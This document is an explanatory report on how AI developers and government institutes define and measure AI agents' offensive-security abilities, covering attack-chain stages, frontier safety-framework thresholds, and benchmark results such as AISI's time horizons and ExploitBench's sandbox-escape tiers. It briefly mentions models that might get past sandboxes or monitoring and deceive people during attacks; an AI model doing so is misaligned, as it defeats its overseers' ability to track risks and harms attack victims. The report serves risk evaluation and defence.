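# Offensive-security skills as a combined capability threshold for AI agents

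## Which skills does an attack need, and why judge them together?

Offensive security is the practice of breaking into computer systems. Criminals and spies do it to steal, extort or disrupt, while penetration testers do it with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before attackers do. Since 2023, AI developers and government institutes have been testing whether language models can do this work, and how much of it they can do without human involvement. Four abilities matter most in these tests: writing code, finding flaws in software, using tools, and carrying out a long operation to completion. A model with only one of these abilities is a useful assistant, but the most serious risk ratings that developers give their models depend on several of them working together.

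### The vocabulary of an attack

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work towards a goal over many steps. If asked for a train ticket, an agent can open the booking site, compare fares and pay, whereas an ordinary chatbot only explains how to buy one. Developers or testers wrap the model in software called a harness, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that two weeks of work on the harness raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The report comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that has produced much of the public evidence on this subject.

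A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets a person do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working way to use that flaw. Someone can know about a vulnerability without having an exploit, just as they could notice that a window latch doesn't catch and still fail to open the window from outside. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, which makes it valuable to attackers because no repair exists yet. Finding one can take experts months, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025).

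Getting through the window is only part of a burglary. Someone has to choose the house, learn when it is empty, find the safe once inside and leave with the contents. An attack chain is the same thing for computers: the sequence of dependent stages from first contact with a target to the attacker's goal. Rodriguez and colleagues use a well-known version from the defence company Lockheed Martin, which has seven stages:

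1. reconnaissance, or learning about the target;
2. weaponisation, or preparing the means of attack;
3. delivery, or getting those means to the target;
4. exploitation, or using a flaw to gain entry;
5. installation, or securing a lasting foothold;
6. command and control, or communicating with that foothold;
7. actions on objectives, or doing what the attacker came to do.

Defenders like this scheme because the stages depend on each other, so they can find the stage where an attack is easiest to interrupt and spend their money there. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage that is very difficult for the attacker a bottleneck, and they argue that the main danger from AI is that attackers will need fewer resources to get through the bottlenecks. Historically, these have limited complicated attacks to well-resourced groups.

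A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained puzzle for practising security skills. The player has to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", which proves that they solved it. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. It contains many machines, and the attacker has to work out which ones to target.

### What each ability contributes

Attackers need to write code, both for the exploit, which is a program or at least a precise sequence of inputs, and for small tools that sort through data or repeat a task across many machines. They also need vulnerability discovery to find a way in. An attacker who cannot find new flaws has to rely on known ones, which a careful target may already have fixed.

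Tool use lets a model run programs and read their output itself. Security work uses command lines, network scanners and analysis programs, and the output of one usually determines what to do with the next. If a model can only produce text, a human has to type the commands and report the results, so the human's patience and skill limit the operation.

Long-horizon execution is the ability to pursue a goal over hundreds of actions, remember what has already worked, and recover when something breaks. Of the four skills, it is the least specific to security, and until recently it was the weakest. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 recorded agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of an operation and could not recover from simple errors without human help. Results from later in 2026 have made that description out of date, but the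 failures show why the ability needs separate attention, because none of them comes from ignorance of computer security.

Security skill is hard to test separately from sustained planning. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI compared how far different models got through a simulated attack before stalling. It cautioned that these results cannot show whether a model stopped because it lacked the security skill for a step or because it could not sustain the planning.

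Attackers use skills beyond these four. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a survey of current practice, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*. The survey's list of tested skills includes social engineering, or deceiving people, which is how many real break-ins begin. The list also includes writing code, finding flaws and using tools. It covers long-horizon execution only indirectly, through tests in which an agent must find its own way through a network.

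### The same skills in ordinary work

Each of the four skills is used in ordinary work. Programmers regularly use models to write code. System administrators run commands and read the output, and companies want any agent they pay for to finish long tasks without supervision.

Defenders need vulnerability discovery too, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS.

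Even the combination of skills has legitimate uses. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own computing infrastructure, and one found a route that depended on five separate steps. The institute's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Penetration testers are hired to find weaknesses like this. The argument for judging the skills together therefore has to be about what an attacker still needs to supply, since the combination, like the individual skills, isn't malicious in itself.

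CSIS explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified person or group, and a ladder is everything they can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, access and staff. Everyone starts with some rungs and AI adds more, so what matters is whether the remaining gaps are still too wide to climb. CSIS therefore warns that "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability". A novice with a model that writes excellent code still has no flaw to exploit and no idea how to run an operation, while an experienced criminal group would mostly save time with the same model. A model with all four abilities could fill most of the gaps for either of them.

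The same skills in a model can also help defenders, though perhaps not as soon as they help attackers. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, but also lets attackers discover and exploit long-tolerated ones at a scale "once unimaginable" (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). His colleague Dave Chismon had argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

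### What severe incidents have had in common

The clearest published case for looking at the combination comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a coding model in February of that year. OpenAI looked back at past cybersecurity incidents that had caused severe harm and found that every one of them had demanded proficiency in three skills:

- discovery of advanced exploits that are useful in real operations;
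- automation of a whole attack, from start to finish, directed at a goal;
- consistency, which lets an attacker scale up the damage, avoid discovery, or both.

Discovering an advanced exploit takes both vulnerability discovery and code writing, and automating a whole attack takes tool use and long-horizon execution. Consistency applies to all four abilities and is easy to underrate. Repeated failures may not matter if nobody notices them, but on a monitored network they set off alarms. OpenAI gives this as one reason to measure how reliably a model finds flaws, since some defences work by detecting large numbers of attempts.

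OpenAI states the finding in one sentence and does not name the incidents there, so outsiders cannot check its reading of any particular case. The selection of incidents also makes the conclusion more likely. OpenAI considered incidents that did severe harm by the routes its own risk framework already describes, automated attacks and the exploitation of important flaws, and it would be odd if those had not required automation and exploits. The claim that each incident needed all three skills, including consistency, is more informative. If that is right, a model that is brilliant at one skill and poor at the others would not have been enough to cause any of the incidents.

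Other developers have reached a similar view from their own testing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from general release. The model could find complex vulnerabilities, but the team was most concerned that it could also turn them into the building blocks of exploits and join those into complete attack chains. The Frontier Model Forum likewise advises its members to consider the relevant capabilities together, as a "constellation of factors".

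An attack can do harm without the full set of skills. OpenAI distinguishes sustained campaigns, which combine many capabilities over time in pursuit of espionage, coercion or large-scale disruption, from what it calls conventional abuse, which covers phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. Conventional abuse is common and requires much less capability. When the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, it added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Such an attack can still badly damage a company. The three-skill analysis concerns only the worst outcomes, so a model that falls short of that threshold may still be harmful.

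### Parts, wholes and promises made in advance

If the danger lies in a combination of skills, testing for it is difficult. A component test examines one skill or one stage in isolation, while an end-to-end test gives the agent a goal and requires it to carry out a whole attack chain. The difference is roughly that between a driving-theory test or a parking exercise and a drive across an unfamiliar city.

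An example from OpenAI shows how an end-to-end attack differs from a CTF challenge. In a CTF challenge, the instructions tell the model which program to analyse. In one scenario on OpenAI's cyber range, the model first had to realise that a server was running a modified program and find a copy of it before it could begin the analysis. Both tasks require the same technical skill, but in the end-to-end scenario the model must also work out that it needs that skill.

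Component tests are still worth running because they are cheaper and easier to repeat, and when a model fails one, it is fairly clear what it failed at. But good scores on component tests do not show that a model can carry out an attack.

Developers compare test results with a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. These include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use and limiting who has access. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as "predefined notions of risk". Defining them early matters because a developer with a finished model and a launch date has an incentive to play down a worrying test result, and a threshold written down beforehand makes that harder to do unnoticed. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold.

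### From quiz questions to cyber ranges

The tests have changed quickly, mostly because models kept getting too good for them. AISI began in 2023 with what it calls chat-based probing, moved on to CTF challenges, and then built simulations of multi-step attacks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

Early benchmarks mostly measured knowledge. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a model knows what a term means or which weakness fits a description, but they reveal very little about whether it can use that knowledge. The benchmarks that the Frontier Model Forum's members cite show a shift toward practical tasks. Four of the five dated 2024 are essentially question sets, including CyberMetric and SecBench, and the fifth, Cybench, consists of CTF challenges. CVE-Bench and CyberGym, both from 2025, test agents on vulnerabilities from real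 software.

Developers began routinely reporting cyber range tests at about the same time. OpenAI introduced its own range with o3 in April 2025, replaced its set of CTF challenges that July to remove trivial tasks, and added range scenarios in three later system cards up to February 2026. In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues complained that existing evaluations didn't cover all the phases of an attack and focused heavily on exploitation, with little attention to reconnaissance or staying hidden. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, writes in *A Frontier Fortnight* that tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a bug in a location it has been given were standard a year earlier but were no longer sufficient.

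By April 2026 the ranges were starting to have the same problem. AISI's main range simulated a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. After a model completed it, AISI concluded that environments without defences would soon be no use for comparing the strongest models. It then built a series of harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, described on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal, so the agent has to find its own.

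## How do safety frameworks define the cyber threshold?

A score on a cyber range means little without a written definition of what level of ability should cause concern. AI developers set these levels, called capability thresholds, in safety frameworks, where they also name the dangers they watch for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the best place to start because its cyber definitions describe skills and OpenAI has applied both of its levels to real models.

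OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical creates a threat with "no ready precedent" and needs safeguards during development as well.

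The text dates from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewrite as under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, using the 2025 definition.

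### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

For OpenAI to rate a model High in cybersecurity, the model must remove existing bottlenecks that stop attackers from mounting more or larger attacks. OpenAI describes two ways a model could do this, and two similar but harder achievements that would make it Critical. In each pair, one involves building exploits (the "exploit route") and the other involves running a whole attack (the "campaign route"). These names are not OpenAI's.

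| Level | Exploit route | Campaign route |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model automates both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | The model automates end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" |
| Critical | With tools but no human intervention, the model develops working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | The model devises novel end-to-end attack strategies and carries them out against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" |

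The two levels are defined slightly differently. OpenAI introduces the routes to High with the word "including", which makes them examples. A model that removed a bottleneck in another way, perhaps by deceiving employees on a very large scale, could in principle also count as High. Critical has a closed list of two conditions, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that a model meets the threshold if either holds.

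Each route combines several skills. The exploit route requires vulnerability discovery, code writing and tool use. To qualify at the High level, a model must both find flaws and write exploits for them. The campaign route relies most on tool use and long-horizon execution, along with whatever security skills the target requires. It does not explicitly require zero-days, so an agent that entered a reasonably hardened network through a known weakness and then reached its goal unaided would seem to qualify at the High level.

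At the Critical level, the campaign route also requires the strategy to be novel. OpenAI reasons that novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. Its examples are operations that involve new zero-days or new methods of command and control, so the novelty can lie either in the flaw or in how the attacker runs the operation.

### What the "or" allows

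A model can become Critical through the exploit route without any evidence that it can choose a victim, move through a network, stay hidden or reach an objective. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, its plain-language explanation of the threshold covered only the exploit route.

This fits awkwardly with OpenAI's own account of past severe incidents, all of which it says required exploit discovery, automation of a whole attack and consistency. A model that qualifies as "Critical" through exploits may have only part of that combination. The definition still makes sense if human attackers can supply the rest. An experienced group already knows how to run a campaign and may lack only the zero-days, so a model that produces many of them removes the main obstacle. The campaign route addresses a different danger, in which a novice has little more than a goal, or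 a model acts without anyone's instructions. These dangers call for different precautions, but the "Critical" label alone doesn't distinguish between them.

OpenAI has been stricter in applying High than the definition requires. A model can meet the definition by any one of its routes, but OpenAI looked for strong results on tests of all three skills before it treated a model as possibly High. It reports that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short because the model was not consistent enough.

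OpenAI's framework also treats long-horizon execution separately, under a research category called "Long-range Autonomy". The category covers a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, including deceiving people where the attack requires it. A model that can produce exploits would need this ability to attack independently, but it has no High or Critical level of its own because OpenAI does not yet consider research categories mature enough for formal thresholds. In the cyber section, OpenAI warns that a model with this ability that could also get past sandboxes or monitoring might undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

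A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, makes the structure even less clear. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It has three cyber tiers, and Tiers 2 and 3 reuse the wording of High and Critical almost exactly. However, the examples listed beside the Tier 2 definition combine scaling up attacks, technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws, goal-oriented campaigns and consistency. Anyone who read that list as a set of requirements would think High much harder to reach than the definition implies.

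The governance document also covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The same description of a model's abilities is therefore used with two very different definitions of disaster. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

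### Google DeepMind's definition by harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) has a single cyber threshold, and its definition lists no skills. A model reaches the threshold if it gives attackers enough "uplift", or help, with high-impact cyberattacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 2%, it would add $1 billion a year in expected harm, whether or not the attack took place. The definition contains no figure for how much additional harm is enough to meet the threshold.

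On this approach it doesn't matter which skills a model has, and a model that is very good at helping human attackers could cross the threshold without completing an attack by itself. This avoids the difficulty with OpenAI's "or", but it also means that no test result corresponds directly to the definition. To apply it, somebody has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, what they would attack and how well defenders would respond. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

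In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), but not for cyber. Cyber does have an alert threshold, meant to warn when a model might reach the full threshold before its next assessment.

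### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no formal cyber threshold. The version effective from 8 July 2026 sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research in important fields. The policy deals with the most extreme harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles duties under laws such as SB 53, California's statute on advanced AI, in separate compliance documents.

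A Frontier Model Forum comparison dated 13 February 2026 can give the opposite impression because it includes a "Cyber Operations" entry for Anthropic, covering the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. However, the comparison predates the third version of Anthropic's policy, which the company introduced eleven days later.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on cyber grounds even though its policy has no cyber threshold. Outsiders therefore had no written level against which to check that decision, and they will have none for the next model unless the policy changes. Anthropic also writes that, for the thresholds it does have, it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed one.

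### What the developers have in common

Behind the different wordings, the Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on two questions:

- Can the model significantly help people with limited expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks?
- Can it carry out an end-to-end attack without human intervention?

The Forum adds that nearly every company treats the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, and that several mention well-protected targets.

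The members' definitions, which the Forum reproduces, only partly support this. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify how skilled the attacker is. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor", with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security, while most of Microsoft's levels concern less skilled people. Only OpenAI and Meta explicitly describe an end-to-end attack. The companies broadly agree about what worries them, but a model could cross one company's threshold and remain below another's.

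Meta instead defines its thresholds by real-world outcomes. One is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate-scale network that follows security best practice. Another is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and repair them. A third is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams conducted at scale, which has little to do with breaking into computers.

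Microsoft has four levels, from Low to Critical, and Critical also has two alternative criteria. A model reaches this level if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or if it enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute novel strategies against hardened targets. The second criterion is unusual because, as the Forum notes, frameworks generally include little about highly skilled attackers, even though such attackers may be able to do the most harm.

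All of these definitions describe the danger from attackers, and the benefit to defenders is mostly a secondary consideration. The Frontier Model Forum expects firms to weigh that benefit when they manage cyber risk, and it notes that what looks advanced today may become routine defensive practice. However, its discussion of thresholds gives no rule for weighing the benefit. OpenAI's definitions do not lower a model's rating for flaws it helps fix, so a model could be rated Critical even if it helped defenders enormously.

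Meta's zero-day threshold comes closest to building defence into the definition, since the model has to find vulnerabilities before defenders do. Google DeepMind considers defence both when estimating harm and when advising developers how carefully to protect a model from theft. It recommends only a moderately high level of security for models that reach its cyber threshold, partly because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model.

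### What the words leave open

OpenAI's framework does not define several of the words that determine whether an agent has met the exploit route to Critical. It is therefore unclear whether an agent would qualify if it worked alone for a week, found zero-days in one fully updated web browser and one operating system, and then built working exploits for them.

The first difficulty is that "hardened" can reasonably describe either software that is difficult to exploit or an organisation that notices intruders. In February 2026, OpenAI said its cyber range did not represent a hardened target because it lacked defences and monitoring that might disrupt a model once it was discovered. By September, in its evidence on Astra, it was describing a browser and an operating system as hardened. Both products resist attack, but nobody is watching them during the test. Meta gives the more concrete examples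 of a fully patched network and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Even so, the Forum finds limited consensus on what counts as best practice in security.

"Many" is no easier to interpret. The imaginary agent has broken two products, which isn't many, though each may run on a vast number of machines. OpenAI doesn't say how many is enough, or whether to count products, types of system or installed copies. Its account of the underlying risk also refers to exploits for "all software", a far more demanding standard than "many" systems.

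The phrase "without human intervention" could exclude almost everything or very little. Choosing the browser, preparing the computer and starting the agent presumably don't count as intervention, since otherwise no test could satisfy the definition. It is less clear whether restarting a stalled run or telling the agent which of its ideas looks promising would count. In its September announcement, OpenAI paraphrased the condition as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser because it could allow a person to guide some steps.

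A smaller problem is that the phrase "of all severity levels", taken literally, would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws. OpenAI presumably means that the model must be able to find even the most severe flaws, but does not state this explicitly.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an article in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls the 2025 text "underspecified" and expresses moderate worry about its thresholds, particularly the cyber ones. The Frontier Model Forum concedes a similar point about its members as a group. Words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave each developer to judge how much help to attackers is too much, which makes it hard to compare companies' decisions.

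There is a reasonable case for some vagueness. Security practice changes, and a precise list of protections from April 2025 might have described an easy target by late 2026. Exact numbers would also give developers something to aim just below. But a company could keep the definition adaptable but still specific by leaving "hardened" in the threshold and publishing, for each assessment, the protections it had in mind and the number of systems it counted.

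A vague threshold does less damage if developers act when they are unsure whether a model has reached it. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out the Critical level. It therefore did not first have to settle what every word of the threshold meant. The company's judgement still matters, because someone has to decide when the doubt is serious enough to act on.

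### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, first interprets the report on a model's test results. It determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It can ask for deeper testing or an independent expert opinion, but the framework does not require it to seek an expert opinion.

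The group's decision is a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A safety committee of the board can review decisions and call for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The people who decide what "hardened" means therefore all belong to OpenAI's management or board.

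Google DeepMind also makes the decision internally, and identifies the decision-maker only as "the appropriate governance function". The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 update as an improvement overall, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework's accountability to outsiders limited.

Anthropic argues that this arrangement should eventually change across the industry. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments set up such a system, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes.

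## What do tests of single skills measure?

Some of the results used to rate a model come from component tests. AISI calls its collection of these tests the narrow cyber suite. By July 2026, the suite had grown to 96 tasks covering vulnerability research, web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). OpenAI also runs component tests, including a set of CTF challenges and CVE-Bench.

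### How a component test works

The test designer starts with a small system containing a known flaw, which they either planted or took from real software where it had been found and repaired. They put a secret string, called a flag, where nobody should be able to read it without using the flaw. The agent gets tools and a short description, and works until it submits the flag or uses up its budget. A program compares the submitted string with the correct one, so nobody has to grade the agent's work by hand.

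A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat each task. AISI usually makes five or ten attempts and reports the average success rate. Other testers report whether the model solved the task at least once, and the chance of doing so in k attempts is called pass@k. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so its pass@5 is about 83%. The 83% is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% is more relevant on a monitored network.

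An automatic check shows that the agent got the flag, but not necessarily how. ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 repaired flaws, uses a second model to judge whether the agent exploited the intended one. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 through the intended flaw. The other 69 successes are still evidence of hacking ability, but they show little about the model's ability to exploit the intended flaws.

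### AISI's four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. It uses a fixed subset of 70 tasks for historical comparisons, divided as follows:

| Level | Typical solver | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Has about 1–3 years of security experience | 25 |
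| Practitioner | Has 3–10 years of experience | 19 |
| Expert | Has more than 10 years of experience | 8 |

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level. AISI gave the model five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A token is a word or part of a word, and the token limit caps how much text the model can read and write. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels, so the results for easy and hard tasks are not directly comparable.

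The 73% is an average over a small number of tasks. If the expert level contained only the eight tasks in the historical subset, one task going from always failed to always solved would raise the average by 12.5 percentage points. The rise from zero is far too large to come from one task, but a difference of a few points between two strong models might mean very little.

These levels describe how difficult a task is for a person working alone, but an agent changes who can solve it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people attempted hard CTF challenges with help from August 2025 chatbots. Both novices and more technical participants found the challenges very difficult, even with eight hours to work. RAND reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges by using agents. It also notes that CTFs measure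 only offence, so they leave out any help AI gives defenders.

### From success rates to a time horizon

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The calculation has four main steps:

1. AISI assigns each task the time it would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.
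2. It runs the model on every task, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, and here it describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the result was 16 minutes. AISI expected the model to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. The figure refers to the expert's working time, not the model's. The model can't necessarily do everything an expert does in 16 minutes, since models fail some tasks that experts finish quickly and easily complete some that take experts longer.

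AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizon of the best model available at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, a rate that would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by nearly six in a year. The February estimate measures growth from late 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

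Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* left open whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The suite had too few difficult tasks to show where the models' success rates would start to fall, so it could not settle the question. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

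The earlier, pre-Mythos trend is better supported, although it is based on few models and AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks. The estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Software engineering results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, involving ten professional security experts, found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models in that study had horizons of about three hours. However, the study required only a 50% success rate, and a lower required rate produces a longer horizon for the same model, so the two studies' growth rates are easier to compare than their horizons.

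### Why the token cap understates ability

AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is a small budget. It keeps the cap so that results from different years remain comparable, and because without it models succeed too often for the calculation to work. As a result, a model may fail a task it could have solved with a larger budget.

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine how far the horizon extends. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time the task takes a person. For both security and software tasks, the token count rises roughly in line with human time. A one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week's work would need billions.

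AISI has since found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate needs some caution because it exceeds the 12-hour task that AISI had earlier described as the longest in its suite. If AISI had not added longer tasks by then, the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data.

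The token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Among models from the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, enough to shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half months.

Attackers have little reason to keep to the smaller budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so the gains continue, but each one costs more than the last.

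The token cap is less of a problem when ranking models. In its July 2026 study of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, AISI matched each model to an older closed model of similar ability. The matches were the same whether AISI used 2.5 million tokens on 70 tasks or 50 million on the full suite.

### ExploitBench: one stage, divided into sixteen steps

Most component tests give a single result for each task, which can hide a lot of progress. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead measures how far a model gets in building an exploit from a vulnerability someone else found. It contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a difficult target because it has several layers of protection, which the benchmark leaves on. Under its bounty rules, Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working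 exploit for any of these flaws.

The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw and the repair that fixed it. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of one stretch of thinking and one tool call. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a limit on money or time would penalise models with expensive or slow providers. The grading software checks for 16 achievements, grouped into five tiers. It changes details of the test between rounds, so a model can't pass by submitting a memorised answer or printing a claim of success.

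Each model tries each flaw three times, and Lee and Brumley count an achievement if it occurs in any run. For three of the nine models, the table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier in May 2026, starting with the easiest tier.

| Tier | What the model achieved | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reached the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
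| 4 | Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | Gained information or control outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Took control of what the program does next | 18 | 1 | 0 |

A pass-or-fail test for triggering the flaw would have put these models fairly close together. But Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on about half the flaws, while the other models almost never did. The highest achievement is running code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos Preview did this on all 18 flaws where it reached the top tier. GPT-5.5 did it on one flaw, and only with OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

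Even a test this controlled measures a model together with its harness. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to keep working or submit partial results, GPT-5.5 reached the third tier on 22 flaws instead of 13. The same reminders lowered the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors.

ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find a flaw, since the repair shows the model where it is. It also excludes most of what happens after a successful exploit, such as avoiding detection or keeping access. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks, because a real attacker might not know which version the target is running. They suggest defenders could use the same tiers to decide which flaws to repair first.

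Government testers also use the benchmark. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, includes ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### Irregular's private tasks

Irregular tests models on what it calls Atomic Tasks. Experts design each task around a basic skill, such as analysing encryption or exploiting a compiled program, and Irregular keeps the tasks secret so that models cannot learn the solutions from published material. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that scores on the easy and medium tasks rose steadily over 18 months. Scores on the hard tasks stayed near zero until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn.

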